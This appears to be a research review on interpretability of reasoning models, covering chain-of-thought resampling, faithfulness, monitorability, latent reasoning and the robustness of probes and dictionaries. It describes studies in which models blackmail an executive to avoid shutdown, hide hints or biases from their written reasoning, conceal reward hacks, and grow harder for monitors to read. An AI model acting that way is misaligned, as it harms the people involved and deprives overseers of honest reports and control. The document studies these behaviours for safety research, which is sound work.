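Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, chose tic-tac-toe because it is small enough to examine completely. It has 5,478 legal positions, and a program can compute the best moves in all of them. They used GRPO to train three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to choose the best move. Before this training, the models found a best move in 0.4 to 8.0% of positions when forced to use the answer format. After it, they found one in 27 to 76%.

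Throughout training, the researchers tested what probes could read from the activations at the end of the prompt. Even before this training, probes in the middle of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could perfectly identify whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal. Probes for symmetry and for the strategic situation, such as a threat that the player must block, did less well. Training changed these imperfect scores by at most 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

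Before training, the middle layers separated positions mainly by whose turn it was, and after training mainly by the stage of the game. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to rely more on information already in the prompt and did not form new strategic concepts.

The unchanged probe scores support only part of that conclusion. The model plays far better, so something in it must have changed, but a new circuit that reads old information would leave the scores unchanged. Probe scores also didn't show how the model used information about impossible positions. Probes distinguished these positions from legal ones perfectly, yet the model kept suggesting ordinary moves.

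To find where the model chooses its move, Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar game positions with different best moves and patched the activation at the answer token from one into the other. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other position's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a patch from an unrelated position. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This shows where the choice reaches the answer token, but the model could have worked it out earlier at other token positions.

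Nagar and Tan also acknowledge that they read activations only at the end of the prompt. Their models write out some reasoning before answering. If they learned in training to construct a strategic analysis in that text, these probes would have missed it.

### Evidence of something new

The case for new structure is stronger for how reasoning unfolds over many sentences. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, took one activation per sentence, compressed it to a short vector zₜ and modelled a chain of thought as movement between a few hidden states:

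zₜ₊₁ = Aₛ zₜ + bₛ + noise

Here s is the current state, and each state has its own matrix Aₛ and vector bₛ. After each sentence the model may stay in its state or switch, with fixed probabilities. The researchers fitted this to four reasoning models and their base models.

| Reasoning model | States in use (base → reasoning) | Probability of staying | Distance from uniform switching |
|---|---|---|---|
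| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Despite the paper's title, the states did not become more persistent in every pair. The only measure that rose clearly in most pairs was the distance from uniform switching, which Harrasse and colleagues call more differentiated transition structure. But this measure is not independent of the others. If a model stays in its state with probability p, and moves to each of the other K − 1 states with a probability of at most 1/K, then the distance is exactly

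p − 1/K

This formula, applied to the first two columns, reproduces all eight values in the last column to within 0.02. The rise therefore reflects more states or longer stays, and gives little evidence about whether the model goes through its states in a more orderly sequence.

The states appear to be real. Shuffling the sentences eliminated the advantage of the model with states over a simpler one without them, and the difference between base and reasoning models remained when the comparison was limited to problems that both had solved. After its activations were pushed towards the transitions of its reasoning counterpart, a base model also solved some problems that it had consistently failed.

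This is evidence that training reorganises reasoning over long stretches, which comparisons of single activations would miss. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is responsible. Three of the four reasoning models learned by imitation, and the fourth, QwQ-32B, changed least on the last measure. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens structure that the base model already has.

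Other evidence comes from what models can solve when they get many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 60% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Base models caught up given enough attempts, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

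The survey also describes opposing results. Liu and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, models can produce solutions that are absent from the base model. Yuan and colleagues, using artificial tasks, found that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if earlier training taught it the elementary skills separately. The model generalised poorly when the earlier training used complete worked solutions.

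Both sets of results could be right. Suppose a solution needs three steps, and the base model takes each with a probability of 5%. It will write the full solution about once in 8,000 attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce it. If training on easier problems first raises each probability to 60%, the full solution appears in 22% of attempts. The model then regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before, even though it could already take each step. This would count as a new mechanism only if something inside the model now coordinates the steps, which success rates can't show.

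Hu and colleagues cite a circuit analysis by Park and colleagues, which found that imitation brought many new attention heads into use for reasoning, while GRPO activated far fewer. The crosscoder results show a difference in the same direction. The circuit analysis also implies that reinforcement learning adds some components to the circuit, though these heads already existed in the base model and may have served other functions there.

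Several other results in the survey suggest that the change is small. The layers that matter most for mathematics remained the same after further training, and tiny additions to a base model's weights could induce much of the reasoning behaviour. A small change fits well with the idea that the model reuses mechanisms it already had, but it doesn't rule out a new circuit, because connecting two existing features may take very few parameters.

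### Larger models and longer training

For models of up to 32 billion parameters trained mostly on mathematics, the evidence favours the view that reasoning training reuses features the base model already had. It is less clear whether circuits are also reused, because few studies have traced the connections between features, and Ward and colleagues found that a signal from the base model had a new effect in the reasoning model. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to leading models, only partly because of those models' size.

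Leading models also undergo much more reinforcement learning, on programming and other long tasks as well as mathematics. As the three-step example shows, the amount of training matters in itself. Each round starts from what the previous round made likely, so a model can gradually move far from its base model even if no single round takes it far. A study that stops after a few thousand updates can't show how far this goes. Developers also usually combine reinforcement learning with imitation, and the two seem to change the model in different ways, so the result for a finished model will depend on the mixture.

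The effects of reinforcement learning can be tested directly on at least one very large model. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base and of R1-Zero, which it trained from that base by reinforcement learning alone. Any difference between them comes from reinforcement learning, without the imitation training that complicates most other pairs. But both models use mixture-of-experts layers, so patching would need separate runs with routing free and with routing fixed. Each also has 671 billion parameters, so even training a crosscoder on the pair would take a lot of compute.

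## Computation that runs through generated text

Most known circuits explain the choice of a single token, but a reasoning model generates thousands of tokens before it answers, and each becomes part of its input. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B hard maths problems, and its responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A circuit for one forward pass shows how the model got from the text so far to the next token, but not how it came to write that text, which may explain much more about the answer.

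### Why single-pass methods fall short

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning needs its own methods of study. In a March 2026 talk on the paper, Macar and colleagues compared the text's role in a reasoning model to that of activations in a forward pass. They named five things that make the text hard to study: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, the lack of gradients and the choice of unit.

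*Serial depth* is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers, so generating 4,208 tokens can involve about 202,000 layers in sequence. Attention lets a layer read what earlier positions computed up to that depth, but nothing deeper, so a result from layer 40 can get back to layer 5 only if the model writes it into the text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a token carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits.

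The model also samples each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. A single chain of thought is one of many that the model could have generated for that prompt.

Because tokens are discrete, a patch that slightly raises the logit of "wait" will usually leave the chosen token and all the later text unchanged. Occasionally it changes the token, and the reasoning then takes a different course. This is similar to the jump that occurs when a router switches experts.

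For the same reason, derivatives don't pass through the sampling step. Attribution patching relies on derivatives, so it can't follow an effect from one sampled token into the next forward pass. Researchers can still apply it to a finished text, but doing so holds the wording fixed, and the wording is what they want to explain.

Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit of analysis because it often matches a single step of reasoning. Tokens are numerous and often mean little alone, while a paragraph may mix several steps.

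### Resampling in place of patching

Where activation patching swaps an activation, resampling swaps a sentence and measures the change in the distribution of answers. To test sentence Sᵢ, a researcher cuts the chain just before it and has the model write, say, 100 new continuations, each starting with some replacement Tᵢ. The researcher then cuts just after Sᵢ and samples another 100. Some replacements will mean nearly the same as the original, so the researcher drops those and computes

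importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(answer | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) ‖ p(answer | Sᵢ) )

where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), summed over the possible answers. The counts below are made up, for a problem whose right answer is 19.

| Continuations | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the original sentence | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After a similar replacement | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| After a different replacement | 60 | 15 | 45 |

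The importance is 0.25 ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.20) ≈ 0.70. Keeping the 40 similar replacements would have lowered it to 0.27, because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again.

The formula doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a signed measure, the *advantage*, which is the change in the expected success rate when the model writes a step. In the example, 47 of the 100 continuations from before the sentence reach the right answer, compared with 80 of the 100 from after it, so the advantage is +0.33. To explain a mistake, a researcher can instead count agreement with the model's original answer as success.

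Resampling takes a lot of compute. For a chain of average length, generating 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences takes about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for offline analysis than for monitoring a model as it works. Resampling also treats the model as a black box, so it can identify the sentence that changed the outcome but not the heads or features that led the model to write it.

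### Plans matter more than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that the model solves 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. They sorted the sentences by function. Calculations made up about a third, plans 16%, and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, 14%. Plans and expressions of doubt had higher importance than calculations, even though they were less common.

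An older method measures how much each sentence matters by interrupting the model after it and forcing an answer. Calculations matter most by this measure, but it leaves out the effect a plan has through later calculations, because the model must answer before doing them.

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each would give 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. The model first followed the reasoning that leads to 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. The chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. The two methods later gave different answers, and the model rechecked the arithmetic and concluded that leading zeros don't count.

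The researchers then looked for signs of these important sentences inside the model. They measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later, and found that some heads, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate their attention on a few sentences. Switching off receiver heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads. However, the attention that receiver heads gave to each sentence was not much more correlated between heads (0.60 on average) than it was for random heads (0.45). In another test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed.

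The three methods give high scores to similar kinds of sentence, but their results for individual sentences agree only weakly, even though Bogdan and colleagues present the methods as converging. For effects on later sentences, the rank correlation with resampling averaged 0.22 for attention from receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, or 0.34 for blocked attention between sentences fewer than five places apart. Some disagreement is expected, since blocking attention measures only direct effects and resampling is noisy. Still, correlations this low mean that attention cannot replace resampling as a way to save compute. A sentence's position also affects its receiver-head score.

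### Removed ideas come back

Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a fictional scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

At first every kind of sentence seemed about equally important, because a model often returns later to an idea that a researcher has removed. The researchers therefore removed the idea each time it came back and counted the removals needed before it stopped returning, a number they call *resilience*. They then recomputed importance using only continuations that never returned to the idea.

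Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four removals, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Plans were much more important, but the measure partly guarantees this, because a chain with no plan to blackmail anyone is very unlikely to end in blackmail. The self-preservation result doesn't have that problem, and it suggests that these sentences did little to cause the blackmail. Macar and colleagues accept that their method can't exclude a motive that acts inside the model without being written down.

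The researchers also compared inserting sentences that the model would plausibly have written at a given point with inserting sentences from elsewhere. All the inserted sentences were meant to discourage the behaviour, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. To get plausible sentences, they sampled many candidates at that point and kept those with the intended meaning. The table shows what happened in the text around the insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

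| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Same model, resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

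Handwritten and borrowed sentences barely changed how often the models ended up blackmailing or whistleblowing, whereas some types of resampled sentence reduced the rate by up to 100%. In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the immediate plan almost as often as a resampled one, so models given handwritten sentences probably returned to their original plan later.

This casts doubt on some earlier evidence that written reasoning has little effect on a model's answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, it may have ignored the text, or read the mistake and corrected it.

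### Hints that models don't mention

A model's written reasoning may be a poor account of how it reached its answer, even if a sentence in that reasoning affects the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention them. Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

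Activations can reveal what the text leaves out. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained probes on activations to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything did as well as a language model that read all the reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) combine activations and text. They translate the model's computation into words at each token, layer by layer, and train a classifier on the result to detect unfaithful reasoning.

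Reasoning text can still affect the answer when it doesn't mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such reasoning can also be faithful. Macar and colleagues tested whether a hint influences the answer through this text. They told R1-Distill-Qwen-14B that a professor favoured a certain wrong option, and found 40 questions on which this raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the start of that chain, adding one sentence at a time and sampling 100 answers at each step.

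The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the chain of thought, and the increase was usually gradual. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. But the researchers had picked chains that ended in the hinted answer, and almost any chain that supports an answer will make the model more likely to give it. A fairer comparison would use chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

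The same pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name. Its reasoning almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity, but differences in the kinds of sentence it wrote accounted for 77.5% of the difference in its decisions between Black women and White men, on average across eight résumés. This may be an overestimate if some of those sentences announced the decision, since the calculation used correlations instead of resampling. A reader of any single chain would have seen ordinary remarks about qualifications, and could have detected the bias only by comparing many chains.

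### Why hard tasks need the text

The main reply to the faithfulness objection is that models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) helped to establish this position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make the argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into elementary operations on at most two numbers and define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest sequence of operations between one piece of readable text and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps.

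Gemma 3 27B can perform at most 11,662 elementary operations in sequence without passing something through the text, and the 1B model at most 4,490. Each model therefore has to use the text to solve any problem that needs more sequential steps than its limit. A person may not be able to follow that text, and nobody knows how much reasoning fits into 11,662 elementary operations. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they could do well only with written reasoning.

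The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Following a professor's hint or acting on a bias triggered by a name takes very little serial computation, so the necessity argument doesn't imply that a model would mention either. The text should therefore contain much of the working for a hard calculation, but it may leave out simple influences on the conclusion, including motives and biases, which are among the things overseers most want to know about.

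Models can also do more and more reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. For now, *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that leading models are generally but imperfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning is usually more informative.

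Training can make a model's reasoning text harder or easier to monitor. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety document on a small experimental run in which training acted directly on the reasoning text. The share of reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the scoring) that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead rewarded reasoning that was informative about the model's output, and the reasoning became easier to monitor.

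### Reasoning in hidden vectors

All of this depends on models reasoning in text. In *latent reasoning*, a model passes a vector from one step to the next instead. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the last layer's activation at one position becomes the input at the next:

zₖ = h_L(k − 1)

Here zₖ is the k-th "continuous thought", and h_L(k − 1) is the last layer's output at the previous position. The model samples no token during these steps.

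The full-bandwidth transformer from Wang, Cai and colleagues keeps the text but adds a hidden channel beside it. Its input at step t is

uₜ = W_H hₜ₋₁ ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ)

where hₜ₋₁ is the last layer's previous output, eₜ is the vector for the sampled token and σ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1. Models of this kind with one billion parameters matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. They often wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the working had moved into the vectors.

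The researchers state that this doesn't increase the order of the total serial depth, because T tokens through L layers take about T × L steps either way. But it greatly increases the part that nobody can read, because the count of opaque steps normally restarts at every token, and here an unbroken path runs through the hidden vectors. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 latent steps, its bound on opaque depth would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026), which counts slightly differently, reports no depth above 17,000 for any open model with written reasoning.

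Smaller steps toward latent reasoning have already caused concern. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that makes less of its thinking visible. The technique, a *looped transformer*, runs some layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That is far from full latent reasoning. But Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and that its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor, though the cause is unclear.

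*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that a Google model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning even though it refines many tokens in parallel.

If models moved from text to hidden vectors, researchers would lose more than a readable transcript. A hidden vector doesn't start with a meaning learned from human writing, as a word does, and training can shape it into whatever helps the next step. Researchers would also lose resampling, because the vectors in the usual latent design are not random and there are no natural alternatives to draw. A replacement would have to come from another prompt, and it might fit as badly as a sentence written by a researcher does.

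In other respects, vectors are easier to study than text. They are continuous and derivatives pass through them, so activation patching and attribution patching could follow an effect across many steps. Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders would become the main ways to read the reasoning, and there is some early evidence that the first two can recover parts of it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites one study in which probes on the vectors detected misaligned reasoning behind an innocent-looking answer, and another in which a method based on the logit lens recovered some intermediate results in arithmetic.

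A readable vector may still have no effect on the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes latent-reasoning models that take shortcuts from the prompt or settle on an answer before the latent steps begin, and cites studies in which performance held up after the vectors were removed. The same problem arose in the hybrid models, where a probe could still read "Alice" after the name had stopped affecting the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* therefore compares the vectors with written steps, then changes the vectors to check whether the output changes as predicted.

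## What has to be rebuilt after a shift

Researchers fit most of their tools, including probes and dictionaries, to one model. When a developer changes that model, researchers have to decide whether to keep the old tools, repair them or train new ones. The right choice depends mainly on how large the change is.

### Small updates and frozen probes

The smallest changes come after a model is finished. A company may *quantise* the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or fine-tune it for a particular use. Fine-tuning is often done with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. QLoRA trains the correction on top of a quantised model.

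Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how these updates affect *frozen probes*, which are trained on the original model and left unchanged. Duan trained probes at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model ought to refuse. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

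| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation aims to keep the model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. The damage to probes also varied greatly by subject. Among probes for personal information, 57% lost at least 0.05 and 28% fell below 0.70, compared with 8% and 0% of refusal probes.

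AUC understates the practical harm. The median probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 AUC, but when Duan set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught ten percentage points fewer of the harmful ones.

The study has 2,520 results, but they come from two models and four subjects, and many differ only in the layer or the training sample. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which updates Duan chose. For example, two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained how the model handles personal information, which the most fragile probes measured.

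New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the performance the old probes had lost, so fine-tuning must have moved the relevant direction without erasing it. This suggests a repair that takes little effort. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model, fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activation Ah′ instead of the new activation h′.

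The repair worked on all 111 probes that needed it. A probe passed if it regained half of what it had lost or scored above 0.70. This was a lenient test, but the scores were much better than it required. Repaired probes for personal information reached an AUC of about 0.86, the same as on the original model. The repair requires a working copy of the original model but no labels.

Dictionaries can also remain useful after some changes to the weights. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) set half the weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B to zero. The original dictionaries did about as well on the resulting models as new ones trained on them. On one measure of how well a dictionary preserves Gemma's predictions, the original scored slightly higher, 0.852 to 0.824.

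### Dictionaries after further training

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into one that follows requests, is a larger change. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one set of dictionaries on the base version of Dream-7B and another on the instruction-tuned version, at six depths. They replaced the tuned model's activations with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured the change in its prediction error. At layers 1 to 23, the choice of dictionary made almost no difference. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base dictionary increased the error much more, including on replies the tuned model had written.

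This looks more encouraging than Duan's results, in which fine-tuning harmed probes at most depths. The models, training and tools all differ, and the tools may explain the contrast. If training turns an activation slightly, a dictionary can probably still reproduce it with a different mix of its roughly 16,000 directions, while a probe has only one direction. If so, a reused dictionary could reconstruct activations well even though some of its labels no longer fit. Wang and colleagues compared reconstructions, not the meanings of individual entries, so anyone who reuses a dictionary should check the labels they rely on.

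### A different way of generating text

Dream-7B is a *diffusion language model*. It starts from a row of masked positions and fills them in over many passes, and each position can attend to text on both sides. During training, developers hide a random fraction t of the tokens and minimise

(1/t) Σ −log p(original token | partly hidden text)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions.

Wang and colleagues had to make two decisions that don't arise with an ordinary model. They had to choose whether to train a dictionary on activations from masked or visible positions, and they did both. They also had to choose when to steer, because the model passes over the same text repeatedly, and they added the steering vector at each of 30 passes. The usual method then worked on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. The dictionaries reconstructed activations well and contained features that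 a language model could describe.

Steering at Dream's deepest tested layer raised the presence of the chosen concept by about 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.03 at the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model used for comparison. But the two models' concept scores were close at the other five layers. Steering on every pass also gives a vector many opportunities to affect the output.

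In an ordinary transformer, the activation at a position never changes once computed, because later tokens can't influence earlier ones. In Dream, features in deep layers kept changing after the model had settled on a word, as the text around it filled in. A result from a probe, or from any other tool that reads activations, therefore applies to a particular pass as well as a particular position.

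### When the architecture is new

Nothing that researchers have trained on one model's activations transfers directly to a model with a new architecture. Often the vector sizes differ, and a dictionary for vectors of 3,584 numbers can't take vectors of 2,560. Matching sizes wouldn't be enough, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary and there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share them. Once the normalisation weights are folded into the matrices that read from and write to the stream, one can replace every activation h with Qh, for any rotation Q, and adjust those matrices to match without changing the model's outputs. But a probe that used to compute w · h would then compute w · Qh, which may be unrelated.

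Researchers can reuse the prompts, labelled examples and training code that went into making the tools. This saves most of the work of building a probe, because collecting thousands of reliable labels takes much longer than fitting a logistic regression.

Duan's repair suggests that researchers could also run the same text through the old and new models and fit a map between their activations. Duan tested this only between versions of the same model. In the experiment that moved a block from Qwen3.5 into Granite, fitted maps worked well in one direction and badly in the other, so a researcher couldn't rely on them. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

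### What new dictionaries cost

For small models, new dictionaries are cheap compared with the model itself. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed to train sparse autoencoders or transcoders as

2ND + 6PD

where N is the number of parameters in the model, P is the number in the dictionaries and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the cost of running the model to collect activations, and the second is the cost of training on them. A model with 7.6 billion parameters, 380 million tokens and about 8,000 features in each of 28 layers needs 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would take about seven hours. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 48,000 times as much.

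Real projects take longer, and cross-layer transcoders take far longer. The GPT-2 and Llama figures below come from *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders. The crosscoder figures come from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), and the Gemma 3 4B figures come from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*.

| Tool | Model | Chip-hours |
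|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | GPT-2 small | 41 (H100) |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Llama-3.2-1B | 141 (H100) |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Gemma-2-9B | about 3,844 (H100) |
| Crosscoder for two versions of a model | Gemma 2 2B | 16 (H100) to collect activations, 10 (A100) to train |
| Five transcoders on all layers | Gemma 3 4B | about 140 (H200) |
| Trial runs on a single layer | Gemma 3 4B | about 300 (H200) |

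Much of the time goes into tuning. In the last two rows, finding good settings at one layer took about twice as long as training five transcoders on every layer. A lab that has already found good settings can skip most of this work when it trains another model of the same kind, but probably not when the architecture is new.

With 24,576 features per layer, the cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small has about 1.7 billion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as the model itself. Even so, it captures only 75% of the variance in the feed-forward outputs. For a mixture-of-experts model, the 2ND term for forward-pass compute counts only the parameters that run on each token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory while it produces the activations.

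### A lens made from derivatives

Some newer methods assume much less about how a model is built. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the *Jacobian lens*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the final activation when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over a thousand prompts:

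Jₗ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)

for all positions t and all t′ from t onwards. The reading of an activation is then

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗ hₗ))

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. An activation goes in, and a ranked list of words comes out: the words that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The correction makes middle layers easier to read, although roughly the first third of the model still gives mostly noise. The basic version also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

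A lens for a new model needs a new matrix for every layer, but no labels or dictionary. *JLence*, an informal reproduction, fitted these matrices on a Mac for four open models with up to 9 billion parameters. *MicroLens* (2026) presents a viewer that can fit a lens to most text-generating transformers. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu used it to repeat part of the Dallas experiment, which originally relied on a transcoder with 30 million features. In Gemma-3-4B, the lens showed "Texas" at the word "Dallas". When they replaced the Texas direction with the California direction at that word, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

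Averaging over contexts is also the lens's main weakness. Suppose a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half. The effects average to zero, so the lens shows nothing, although the direction matters in every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the general point that an average Jacobian need not behave like the Jacobian of any actual context.

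Zahedi and colleagues found what looks like this problem in practice. When they swapped one country's direction for another's, the model gave the new country's capital 73% of the time, compared with 99% when they copied in the whole activation. On questions about opposites, swapping directions almost never worked, but copying the activation worked 80% of the time. The activation therefore held the word in most cases, but the lens usually failed to detect it. Words with many dictionary senses were harder to read than words with few, as expected if a word's effect depends on context.

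The lens needs only a residual stream and derivatives, so it should run on most of the architectures in this report, including recurrent ones. But it has the same limits as other derivative-based methods. In a mixture-of-experts model it leaves out the effect of switching experts, and in a reasoning model it can't follow an effect through a newly sampled token. In a model with several residual streams, it would need derivatives for all of them. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tries the lens on models that run the same layers repeatedly, and argues that its failures can reveal something about the architecture.

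### Descriptions in plain language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and had a model describe activations in sentences. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* reads only z and produces an activation ĥ. Training proceeds in two stages:

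1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises pieces of text. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild h more accurately from them.

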